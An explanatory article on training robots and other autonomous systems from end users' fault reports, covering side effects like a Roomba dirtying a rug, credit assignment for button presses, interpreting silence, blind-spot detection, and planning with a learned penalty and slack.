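# Training autonomous systems on fault reports from their users

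## What user fault reports are and how they enter training

Training on fault reports is a way to correct an autonomous system after its release. A robot, car or software assistant that passed its designers' tests can still do things in use that nobody tested for. The first person to notice is often an end user, someone who uses the system for their own purposes. A fault report is any deliberate signal from that person that the system has just done something unwanted, and the simplest is a button press. Developers can turn these reports into training data and use it to change what the system does.

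*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the example of a robot pushing a box across a room to show how a system can do its task well and still do damage. The robot has to move the box as quickly as possible, and the shortest route crosses a rug, so the robot dirties the rug. It plans with a model, which describes the situations it can meet and what each action leads to. It also has a reward, the number that training tries to make as large as possible. Here, each move takes one unit of time and lowers the reward by 1. Suppose the straight route takes ten moves and the route around the rug takes fourteen. Their rewards are −10 and −14, so the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, will always send the box over the rug. The robot has planned correctly, but its reward doesn't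 account for the dirt.

The dirty rug is a side effect, meaning an unwanted effect of the system's actions that its model of the task leaves out. To fill this gap, these researchers propose adding a penalty function, a learned estimate of how bad each action is in each situation, which stays separate from the reward for the task. In their simulated room, pushing the box carries a penalty of 10 over one kind of surface, 5 over another, and none over the rest. A planner can use these penalties to weigh a dirty rug against four extra moves, within whatever slack (loss of task performance) the user accepts.

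The penalties are hard to write in before the robot ships because the designer doesn't know the user's environment or tolerance. The same work defines the probability of a side effect as a function N(ζ, E) of the robot's path ζ and the environment E. The penalty depends on these and on the user's tolerance, θ. One home has a washable mat where another has an heirloom, and an owner may prefer some dirt to waiting ten times as long for the box. Designers also leave out things that look irrelevant to the task, such as a rug when they are thinking about boxes.

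*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 overview of the field by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, adds software upgrades and cultural differences between developers and users to the causes of negative side effects. They conjecture that many side effects are bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to justify withdrawing the product. User reports are most useful for these side effects. A report comes after the fault, so the method suits faults that leave a rug dirty far better than a car's failure to recognise a construction worker's hand signals.

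### Side effects in products that people own

Oregon State University hosts a public repository of side effects in real systems. Its best-known entries concern the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by iRobot. In American homes in 2016 and 2019, Roombas ran over dog faeces and spread the mess around the room. The repository also records whether the system finished its task, and in these cases the Roomba completed its cleaning cycle. Another Roomba completed its cycle but chipped the paint off the bottoms of doors. Anyone who judged these machines by completed cycles would have counted all these runs as successes.

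In South Korea in 2015, a Roomba got stuck in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and the fire department had to free her. Unlike in the previous case, the machine could not finish, which makes the fault easier to detect automatically. According to the 2021 overview, the problem emerged only once the product had reached Asia, so it is also a fair example of an environment that the original tests missed.

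The repository draws on news and scientific reports selected by researchers, and it shows what kinds of side effect occur but not how often. An iRobot spokesman did comment on how often Roombas spread dog faeces, telling the Guardian, "Quite honestly, we see this a lot." Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around People’s Homes* repeated the remark.

### From a fault to a changed system

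Saisubramanian and colleagues describe three core steps in the method: collect data on the side effect, learn a penalty from the data, and plan again with the penalty included. In a product, a user must first notice the fault and bother to report it, and afterwards the developer must test the changed system and release it. Information can be lost at any of these steps.

Some faults go unreported because users don't notice the damage or don't connect it to the machine. The Next Web's *A Roomba tried to vacuum dog poop* (2016) recounts the most famous Roomba incident, in which the machine began its round at 1:30 in the morning, when few owners are watching. That owner could hardly miss the mess, but an owner might not notice chipped paint behind a door, or might see it and blame the children. The noticing rate, the probability that a user reports a fault given that it occurred, therefore differs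 from one fault to the next, and the developer sees only the reports.

Next, the report has to become a label, which is a judgement about a particular action in a particular situation, such as "pushing the box on the rug is unacceptable". A button press records neither the action nor the situation, so the developer has to recover both from the system's records and, because people press late, work out which earlier action the press refers to. Some of the context may never reach the developer. iRobot's privacy policy, as Mozilla's *iRobot Roombas* summarises it, allows the company to collect images from inside the home only if the owner chooses to share them. The label can also omit severity. In the box-pushing work, every disapproved action gets the same penalty, equal to the worst in the problem, so the learner can't distinguish a faint smudge from a ruined rug. If the user objects only to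 severe damage, the smudge never enters the data.

The robot then has to generalize from a handful of labels to thousands of situations. Saisubramanian and colleagues fit a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the penalty from features of the situation. For the box, the features are whether the robot is pushing it and what type of surface is under it, so reports about one rug can protect every rug of the same type. Relying on these features is also a weakness, because a robot that doesn't store surface type can't link the complaint to the surface.

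More reports do not fill that gap, and they can make the learner perform worse. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a test in which 500 simulated people taught a robot arm, each with one demonstration followed by ten stated preferences. One of the learning methods could use only two of the three features that mattered for the task. It performed worse as the preferences came in because it treated every answer as information about those two. This mechanism does not depend on the teachers being simulated. A learner with no feature for "rug" will attribute the fault to something else, perhaps the speed of the push or the time of day.

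The last step is testing. A developer who rewrites the reward may have to suspend the service and re-examine the whole system, because the new reward can worsen performance on the task or introduce new risks. Keeping the penalty separate from the reward leaves the tested part unchanged, but tests can still miss side effects. Saisubramanian, in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, points out that developers usually evaluate such systems by aggregate accuracy on the assigned task, which often hides these effects. If the original test measured only the time to move the box, rerunning it after the update will not show whether the rug is any cleaner.

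### Stopping, informing and training

Many fault reports are never used for training. Some only stop the system, as when an owner switches off a vacuum cleaner, wipes the floor and starts it again the next day with nothing changed. Others reach an engineer. In Boston in 2018, prototype self-driving cars that avoided all obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move, and a driver had to take control and startle the birds. This takeover (a person stopping the system or taking control of it) solved the problem for one car on one street. Developers later solved it more generally by programming the cars to edge forward, again without using a learning algorithm.

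iRobot's answer to the pet problem also came as a redesign. IFLScience's *Roombas new design update should help pet owners avoid a pooptastrophe* describes a later model, the j7+, which identifies pet waste, steers round it and sends the owner a photograph. An engineer who reads a complaint can conclude that the machine needs a better way to see. A penalty function cannot supply a missing sensor.

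When a system trains on fault reports, each report serves as data that changes the policy, without anyone having to diagnose the case by hand. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that even an emergency stop should work this way. Someone who switches a robot off in a panic has shown that whatever it was about to do was very bad, and the robot should learn to avoid it. They also note that letting users' behaviour reshape the reward takes control away from the designers. This may be desirable in a home robot but is dangerous in a car, where designers may need to fix certain limits beforehand. That seems right, and it suggests that how much an emergency stop can change the reward should depend on the product.

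### The forms that feedback takes

A button press is one of several forms of user feedback. Some feedback is a fault report in the strict sense, some is an answer to a query (a request by the system for the user's judgement), and some is implicit, meaning a judgement inferred from what the user does anyway.

| Form | What it gives the learner | What it demands of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Button press | Something just now was unwanted; neither cause nor remedy | One movement, at the right time |
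| Approval or disapproval | Whether a given action is acceptable in a given situation | A verdict, often on an action seen out of context |
| Correction | An acceptable action to replace the bad one | Watching the system and knowing better |
| Takeover | The moment at which a person would no longer let the system go on | Constant readiness and the skill to step in |
| Demonstration | One acceptable way to do the whole task | Doing the task oneself |
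| Rating | How good a result was overall, without saying which part | A moment's thought afterwards |
| Implicit feedback | A hint whose meaning the developer must guess | Nothing extra |

Forms of feedback that convey more information generally take users more time or effort, but they still leave gaps. A demonstration gives no information about situations the demonstrator never entered. A correction, in the scheme of Saisubramanian and colleagues, marks every other action in that situation as unacceptable, including good detours the user didn't choose. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) assigns each form two numbers, one for the probability that the user will reply and one for the time or mental effort required, so that a robot can weigh these against what it could learn.

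Jeon and colleagues offer a way to put such different signals on one scale. They treat each as a choice among options, some of which the user never saw listed. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the choice compares two courses of events: the robot stops where it is, or it carries on. If r is the reward that the person really has in mind, the model gives

P(off) = exp(β·r(stop)) / [exp(β·r(stop)) + exp(β·r(carry on))]

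where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The learner reverses the calculation and asks which rewards would make the observed choice likely.

A small grid containing a rug and a goal illustrates how comparisons and demonstrations differ in what they reveal about a person's reward function. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, that choice rules out every reward function under which walking on the rug is good. It reveals nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more, including reward functions under which reaching the goal is bad, because the demonstrator could have gone elsewhere.

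All this depends on a correct account of how people choose, which is hard to get. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which humans rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected. An owner who expects little of a vacuum cleaner may not report a fault that a more optimistic neighbour would. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the learner's model of the human is wrong, the reward it infers can be worse than one a designer writes by hand.

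### Users, annotators and monitors

Much of what researchers know about human feedback comes from people who are not end users. Paid annotators judge samples chosen by a developer. They follow instructions, judge many samples because that is their job, and don't have to live with the system's behaviour. Safety monitors, such as the test driver in a prototype car, know the system well and watch it continuously to prevent harm. There are few of them because constant attention is expensive. Some work remotely. *A Tale of Two Suggestions*, by Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova, considers robots that call on a centre of operators after a failure. To study how such operators respond to advice, Banerjee and colleagues recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks, to stand in for them.

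End users of a cleaning robot know things that annotators and monitors cannot, above all what their own home is like and how much dirt they will tolerate. They usually know little about how the robot represents the world. They want a clean floor, and reporting a fault is an interruption. There may be millions of users, but each sees one robot for part of the day, and often sees only the floor after it has finished.

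Whether a user was asked for a judgement also affects its value as data. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates feedback that people give on request from feedback that they volunteer. A developer who requests feedback chooses the cases and so knows how the sample was selected, but can only estimate how volunteers choose theirs. The paper gives the example of the optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat assistant, where a click from someone who seldom uses them signals an unusually strong reaction. Volunteered complaints therefore cannot substitute for the same number of annotators' verdicts, and a lack of feedback could mean that users were satisfied, indifferent or absent.

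## Turning a button press into a training label

To turn a button press into a training label, the developer has to decide which action the owner meant, how bad it was, and how to interpret the hours when nobody pressed the button. Most methods for this come from experiments in which people had agreed to teach a simulated agent. Feedback is harder to interpret when it comes from an owner who is cooking dinner in the next room.

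### Which action the press refers to

A person needs time to see a fault, judge it and press the button. This delay hardly matters for a system that acts once every few seconds, because the press arrives before the next action. A system that acts several times a second has taken other actions by then, and a naive learning algorithm would attribute the fault to whatever the system was doing when the press arrived.

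Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with both cases. In their method, TAMER, a person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. From these presses the agent learns to predict how the trainer would judge each action in each situation, and it takes the action with the best predicted judgement. For fast agents, Knox and Stone add a delay distribution, a curve f that gives the probability of each possible reaction time. A time step that began b seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it receives

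credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = e to x = b,

which is the probability that the person was reacting to something in that step. The credits of all the steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody reacts faster.

In one of Knox and Stone's test tasks, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that a reaction was equally likely to take any time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Suppose a floor robot with the same timing clips a table leg and its owner presses the button.

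| Time before the press | What the robot was doing | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45–0.60 s | Steering at the table leg | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | Hitting it | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | Backing away | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0–0.15 s | Driving on | none | 0 |

The learner averages the features of the four steps, weighted by these proportions, predicts a judgement from the average, and compares it with the judgement the person gave. It then corrects its estimates in proportion to the credit each step received. Here a quarter of the blame goes to backing away, which was the right thing to do. Over many presses this error should shrink if the robot does different things after different collisions. If it always backs away, the learner can't separate the effect of backing away from that of the action that led to the collision, and will keep rating backing away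 too low.

The method worked well for attentive trainers. Nine people taught agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, when other methods had learned little or nothing. The best automatic methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so the human presses made learning faster but did not lead to a high final score. Nineteen people trained the car, and the four without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to agents that learn with a neural network, and these agents outscored their trainers on the video game Bowling after seven minutes of training.

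Researchers have not settled on a delay curve. *Deep TAMER* compared a flat distribution from 0.28 to 4 seconds with a humped one, a gamma distribution. Their average delays are about 2.1 and 0.6 seconds, so using one or the other assigns the blame to quite different parts of the log. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a fixed delay of just over one second, while earlier work with a different robot and trainer had used 0.2 seconds. It treated the delay as a setting to be chosen for each trainer and task. A survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), called the choice of distribution largely unexplored and noted that many researchers just use a flat one. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which studied tone of voice as feedback, still used the humped curve.

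All these curves cover a few seconds because they describe someone who is watching. Knox and Stone regard this as the main advantage of a human trainer, who can foresee an action's long-term effects and judge it immediately, so the learner never has to search the whole history for a cause. They left tasks where the behaviour is hidden or its results are delayed for later work. Household robots often do such tasks. An owner who finds a scratched door in the evening could be reporting any of several hundred actions, and a reaction-time curve can't narrow them down. The developer would do better to ask what the owner saw and where, and to search the log for the last time the robot was at that door.

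### A score or a comparison

Once the developer knows which action the press refers to, they have to decide what quantity it measures. Knox and Stone treat it as a score for the action. They assume the trainer has already allowed for the action's consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest score. If people did press this way, the same action in the same situation would get the same response regardless of what the agent had been doing before.

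MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, and gave feedback after each step on a slider from −50 to 50. Each participant first watched the dog behave badly, tolerably or well for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same tolerable route, so only the dogs' earlier behavior differed. The median feedback on the first step of that round was +24 from people whose dog had been bad, −23.5 from those whose dog had been tolerable, and −18 from those whose dog had been good.

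MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people compare an action with what the agent usually does. The standard name for such a comparison is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions it usually takes there. For the robot with the box, suppose the owner counts a dirty rug as a loss of 10, so that the straight route over the rug is worth −20 and the detour −14. If the robot goes straight nine times in ten, V is −19.4, so the detour has an advantage of +5.4 and the straight route −0.6. Once the robot takes the detour nine times in ten, V is −14.6, and the advantages become +0.6 and −5.4. When it always takes the detour, the detour's advantage is zero.

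MacGlashan and colleagues expect feedback to fade as behaviour improves. Their algorithm, COACH, uses each press directly as an estimate of the advantage. A positive press makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and no press leaves the policy unchanged. The agent therefore keeps a learned habit after the trainer stops praising it.

In TAMER, rewarding a behaviour may not strengthen it. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that was meant to stay put whenever a ball was in view and drive forward if there was only a cylinder. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, then trained it to drive towards the cylinder, and then showed it both. It correctly stayed, but when they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so the estimated score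 for staying dropped below the score for driving. COACH avoids this because any reward for staying strengthens staying. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

The dog experiment is also a problem for the comparison reading. A dog that was tolerable throughout was doing what it usually did, so its advantage was zero, yet people marked it down sharply. Perhaps they had expected it to improve. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent gets better. Feedback is probably closer to a comparison with what the person expects, and usual behaviour is only one source of expectations.

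Neither interpretation is reliable for every user. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) considers users who reward what has just happened and ignore later consequences. TAMER then learns a bad policy because it chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.

The formula in the rug example implies a problem for fault buttons, though nobody has tested this on owners. A robot that nearly always dirties the rug gets only a mild −0.6 for doing it again. If people really respond this way, a chronic fault draws fewer complaints than a new one, and complaints can fall either because the robot has improved or because the owner has got used to the fault. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can also fade because trainers get tired.

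### What silence means

Users leave most actions without comment, so how silence is interpreted affects far more data than how presses are interpreted. TAMER ignores silence, since the trainer may have looked away or left. This is cautious, but it loses information whenever users have regular habits about when to press the button.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model those habits with three numbers. The user misjudges an action with probability ε. Having judged it correct, the user stays silent with probability μ+, and having judged it wrong, with probability μ−. This gives

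P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)·μ+ + ε·μ−

P(silence | wrong action) = ε·μ+ + (1 − ε)·μ−.

If a user praises good actions and lets bad ones pass, with μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, silence follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so it is strong evidence of a mistake. For a user with the opposite habit, the figures swap and silence is strong evidence that the action was correct. A learner that mistakes one habit for the other will therefore treat evidence of a mistake as evidence of a correct action, or the reverse. If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence carries no information.

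Loftin and colleagues studied how people give feedback by having volunteers, some recruited from dog-training forums, teach a cartoon dog to chase rats. In 125 of 227 sessions, the volunteers mostly rewarded correct moves and stayed silent after mistakes. In 93 they usually responded to both, and in only 6 they punished mistakes and stayed silent after correct moves. On Mechanical Turk, responding to both was by far the most common approach. Given a choice, hardly anyone teaches by complaint alone, but users of a product with only a fault button have to. The developers of such a product should be wary of borrowing estimates from studies in which people could also give praise.

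Their first learning algorithm reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that average feedback as a numerical reward. The version they tested ignored silence, so this result doesn't show that silence helped. A second study provides better evidence. It tested an algorithm that estimates each user's habits from situations where explicit feedback has already settled the right action. This algorithm needed significantly fewer steps to reach a fully correct policy than the version that ignored silence, though the two were about level until the dog had three-quarters of its moves right. Only 26 people completed a session in that study, and most favoured praise.

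With a fault button the same reasoning needs only the noticing rate, the rate of false presses and the rate of faults. Suppose, as an invented case, that faults occur in 5% of runs, that users report 40% of them, and that they also press the button by mistake in 2% of fault-free runs. In 1,000 runs there are 50 faults, of which users report 20. The other 950 runs produce 19 false presses. By Bayes' rule,

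P(fault | press) = 20 / (20 + 19) ≈ 51%

P(fault | silence) = 30 / (30 + 931) ≈ 3.1%.

So a press indicates a real fault only about half the time, even though these users correctly stay silent in 98% of fault-free runs. Silence lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to 3.1%, and a developer who labelled every silent run as good would put 30 of the 50 faults into the training data as examples of proper behaviour. These figures correspond to an ε of about 4.8% in Loftin and colleagues' model. That rate is plausible, since they estimated 8.5% for their volunteers and 3.4% for one of their Mechanical Turk groups.

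The noticing rate matters a great deal, as one can see by changing it and leaving everything else alone.

| Noticing rate | Chance of a fault after a press | Chance of a fault after silence | Presses per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 4.6% | 24 |
| 40% | 51% | 3.1% | 39 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.5% | 64 |

The number of faults is the same in each row. A developer who only counted presses would think the first product was the safest, and would mistake training that made faults harder to see for progress. The true fault rate is the press rate minus the false-press rate, divided by the difference between the noticing rate and the false-press rate: (0.039 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.05. The noticing rate can't be calculated from the presses alone, so someone has to inspect a random sample of runs, including runs with no press, and see what fraction of the faults users reported.

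One silent run multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.6 / 0.98, or about 0.61. Ten silent runs in the same situation would cut the odds to less than a hundredth of their starting value, but only if the user had a fresh chance to notice the fault each time. If nobody looks behind the door on any of the ten days, no one will report the chipping paint, even as it gets worse.

A system can at least record whether anyone was there. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes robots and cars that operate at several levels of autonomy. In its example, the possible signals are approval, disapproval, override and "no feedback", and the system learns from experience how likely each one is for a given action in a given situation. It counts "no feedback" only at the level where a person is supervising and could have stepped in. At the fully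 autonomous level nobody is present, so the system records no signal. A home robot could use a rougher version of this rule and give less weight to silence when the house was empty.

### When identical situations draw opposite labels

Some contradictory labels come from accidental button presses. Others arise because the user can see a feature that the system doesn't detect, which also happens in the box-pushing experiments. For example, a car that cannot detect flashing lights will record an ambulance and a white van as the same situation. If passengers approve of how the car behaves near the van but object to the same behavior near the ambulance, the log will contain both verdicts for one situation.

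*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) calls such a region a blind spot. The agent makes errors there that it cannot predict, because it can't tell the dangerous cases from the harmless ones. Majority voting is a poor way to find blind spots. Robohub's *Identifying artificial intelligence blind spots* gives the example of a car that acts correctly nine times out of ten in an ambulance situation, which a majority vote would label safe. Unacceptable actions are rare almost everywhere, so a learner trained on such votes learns to predict that everything is safe.

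Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method for combining unreliable labels from many annotators. It uses the same data to estimate both which situations are blind spots and how often blind spots and safe situations draw complaints. It starts with a rough guess about which situations are blind spots and uses that guess to estimate the complaint rates. It then uses the rates to revise the guess, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Each situation ends up with a single label and a degree of confidence in that label.

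A majority vote would label a situation safe whether it had one complaint among ten labels or two among twenty, but the algorithm gives these cases different probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that it estimates a complaint rate of 10% in blind spots and 1% in safe situations, and that one situation in ten is a blind spot. The situation with one complaint then has a 32% chance of being a blind spot. The one with two complaints has a 67% chance, even though the proportion of complaints is the same, because two stray complaints in a safe situation are much less likely than one.

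These labels cover only situations that somebody has judged, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues train another model to predict the agent's blind spots elsewhere. They calibrate it so that its confidence estimates are reliable even though bad cases are rare. MIT News reported that some earlier methods also took human feedback during real-world tests but used it only to update the system's actions, without identifying blind spots. Identifying them matters for a fault button because, if the car can't detect flashing lights, no change of policy will make it behave well near both the ambulance and the van. If the situation is flagged as a blind spot, the car can slow down or hand over to a person.

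The missing feature itself is harder to recover. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* uses human demonstrations to look for features that explain the person's actions but that the agent ignores. It then trains the blind-spot model on the places where the person and the agent chose different actions. In tests in two domains, this let the agent hand control to the human before dangerous errors. A button press alone would not be enough to find those features, because it doesn't record what the user was looking at.

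### A stop as a choice between two futures

A press that halts the machine carries more information than one that only registers a complaint, because the user has to accept a half-cleaned floor. In the formula Jeon and colleagues use for switching a robot off, the unfinished cleaning lowers the reward for halting. The probability of a stop depends only on the difference in reward between halting and carrying on, and on β, which measures how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher reward.

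Suppose the robot is again about to push its box over the rug. An undelivered box is worth −15 to the owner, and going on is worth −10 if she doesn't mind the dirt and −20 if she does. The robot initially gives the two cases equal probability, and then she hits the stop button. With β = 1, an owner who minds would stop the robot 99.3% of the time and one who doesn't would stop it 0.7% of the time, so the robot should now put the probability that she minds at 99.3%. With β = 0.2, the two stopping rates are 73% and 27%, and the robot should put that probability at only 73%. How much the robot should learn from the button press depends heavily on β, which the developer has to estimate.

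The formula also treats silence as evidence, which leads to large errors when users are inattentive. If β is 1 and the owner lets the robot cross the rug, the robot's estimate of the chance that she minds falls from 50% to 0.7%. But an owner in another room hasn't chosen anything. If she watches only 40% of the runs, silence has a probability of about 60% if she minds and nearly 100% if she doesn't, so the estimate should fall only to 38%. A term for attention is easy to add, and any product that learns from the absence of stops needs one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the formula with its original two options, halting and carrying on, and without an attention term. That is reasonable in its setting, where the teacher is there to teach. Models of when real drivers and operators step in have to be more elaborate.

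A complaint made after the event doesn't fit this choice, because there is nothing left to halt. For punishment in general, Jeon and colleagues use the course of events the person expected in place of the halted one. A press then means that the robot did worse than expected, which is close to the comparison in COACH and fits the scolded dogs better. But the developer never observes that expectation and has to guess it.

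Treating every signal as a choice lets the learner combine different kinds of signals. If the signals are independent given the reward, the learner multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind. Three presses in a row from an annoyed owner are not independent evidence, so the developer should merge such bursts first. Jeon and colleagues also point out that the choice of signal is informative. Someone who switched the robot off when they could have nudged it aside probably thought a nudge would not be enough. The learner gets this information only if the product offers more than one control and the user knows about them.

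### Reading faces to avoid the button

Many of these difficulties arise because people seldom press the button. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to replace the button with facial expressions and head movements, which people produce anyway. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care, but nobody asked them to teach it. A neural network then learned to estimate the reward at each moment from a short stretch of the surrounding video. Cui and colleagues report that the network could rank the events by reward, improve the taxi's behaviour from live reactions, and judge a robot arm sorting cans, a task it had not been trained on.

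Facial reactions are a weak signal, however. Before building the network, six of the researchers watched the recordings without knowing what the taxi's events meant and tried to rank the events from the viewers' faces. Five did better than chance on average, but only one of them did so significantly. A smile can mean satisfaction or frustration, and a reaction may come after a variable delay or even before the event, when the viewer sees a crash coming. Delay curves that begin 0.2 seconds after the event miss these early reactions. The viewers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at, whereas a camera in a kitchen would also record reactions to other things, such as a burnt onion.

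## Learning a penalty and planning around it

Labels change what a robot does only when a planner uses them. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed a way to plan with them in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) and developed it in full in their 2022 study of the box and the rug. The robot plans again with the learned penalty, putting its task first and avoiding side effects second. The slack limits how much extra time it may take to keep the rug clean.

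The method applies only to side effects that follow immediately from an action, occur every time the robot takes that action in that situation, and leave the robot able to finish its task. The side effects must also be tolerable, such as a dirty rug.

### Two objectives in order

The planner works on a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions made step by step. It consists of a set of situations, or states, S; a set of actions A; a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the robot got there. A discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of following policy π from state s is

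V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′.

The robot's original model has a single reward, R₁, for the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues add a second, R₂, for the learned penalty, and leave the states, actions and transitions unchanged. The planner optimizes R₁ first and uses R₂ to choose among the policies that do well enough on the task. This is called a lexicographic ordering, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same.

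Without slack, the penalty could only break ties, so a robot with one fastest route would take it whatever lay in the way. The slack δ widens the choice to policies whose expected task reward is within δ of the best. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) introduced this combination of ordering and slack. In its example, an alert driver puts travel time first but accepts a ten-second delay to use roads where the car can drive itself.

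### Three routes and a slack

Suppose the robot can push its box to the goal by three routes. The shortest takes 10 steps and runs the length of the rug, for a penalty of 30. Another takes 11 steps and crosses a corner of it, for a penalty of 10. The third takes 13 steps and avoids the rug. Each step takes one unit of time, and the slack is in the same units.

| Slack | Routes within the slack | Route the robot takes | Penalty |
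|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 steps | 10 steps | 30 |
| 1 | 10 or 11 steps | 11 steps | 10 |
| 3 | 10, 11 or 13 steps | 13 steps | 0 |

A slack of 2 would give the same result as a slack of 1, because no route takes 12 steps.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that lets the robot avoid side effects completely. It solves the task once with every action available, then again with every action that causes a side effect disabled. The slack is the difference between the two expected rewards, here 13 − 10 = 3. If the robot can't reach the goal with those actions disabled, the algorithm returns infinity and the user has to choose a slack. The user can also overrule a finite slack that would make the robot too slow.

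The algorithm needs information about which actions cause side effects. In a real home that information comes from the feedback, so the calculated slack will be too small if a side effect goes unreported. The algorithm also doesn't account for whether the last improvement is worth having. In the example, the first extra step removes a penalty of 20 and the next two remove only 10, and some owners would rather stop at 11 steps. The researchers suggest showing the user what happens at several slack values, which seems better than providing a single number.

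Comparing whole routes is a simplification, however. The planner in the 2022 study applies its restriction action by action. In each state s, the actions that remain allowed when it turns to side effects are

A₂(s) = { a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η }, with η = (1 − γ)δ.

Q₁(s, a) is the expected task reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can for the task. The maximum is over all available actions a′. An action stays on the list if its Q₁ value is no more than η below the best action's. Wray and colleagues chose this value of η to cover the worst case. If the robot lost η at every step forever, its discounted losses would add up to η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ, so the total loss can never exceed the slack.

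This guarantee makes the rule strict about a single large choice. Suppose γ = 0.95, as in the 2022 experiments, and the three routes part at the first step and never meet again. A slack of 3 gives η = 0.15. After discounting, the 11-step route loses about 0.6 at the fork and the 13-step route about 1.7, so the rule forbids both and the robot keeps dirtying the rug. The owner would have to set a slack of about 34 to allow the clean route, a detour of three steps. The rule is this strict because it limits the total loss of a robot that loses a little at every step, but this robot loses time only at the fork.

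Wray and colleagues say that developers can relax the bound in practice. The proof then no longer holds, and a robot with many small detours available might exceed its slack. Side effects fell greatly in the 2022 simulations, which used slack values calculated by the algorithm above, so the limit on single actions was presumably looser there than in this example.

### Why not use a single reward?

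A developer could fold the reports into the task reward so that the planner optimizes a single number. The simplest version minimizes steps + w × penalty, where w is a weight. For the three routes, this gives 10 + 30w, 11 + 10w and 13. The robot takes the shortest route if w is below 0.05, the clean route if w is above 0.2, and the middle route in between.

The weight sets how much extra time the robot will spend to avoid a given amount of dirt, and few owners could put a number on that. A slack only requires them to say how long they are prepared to wait. It also caps the delay, which a weight does not. If w is 1 and something blocks the middle route, the robot will accept any clean route shorter than 40 steps. False reports can also cause long delays. If accidental presses put a penalty of 100 on a harmless route, a robot with this weight will spend up to 100 extra steps avoiding it, but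 one with a slack of 3 will spend at most 3.

There are also compromises that no weight can produce. If the middle route instead took 12 steps and had a penalty of 20, a robot with a slack of 2 would take it, but a robot with a weight never would, because w would have to be above 0.2 for this route to beat the short one and below 0.05 for it to beat the clean one. Wray and colleagues prove a related result for problems in which the order of the objectives changes from state to state. In their four-state example, one pair of states requires a weight of exactly one third on the first reward and the other pair requires two thirds, so no single weighting reproduces the ordered policy.

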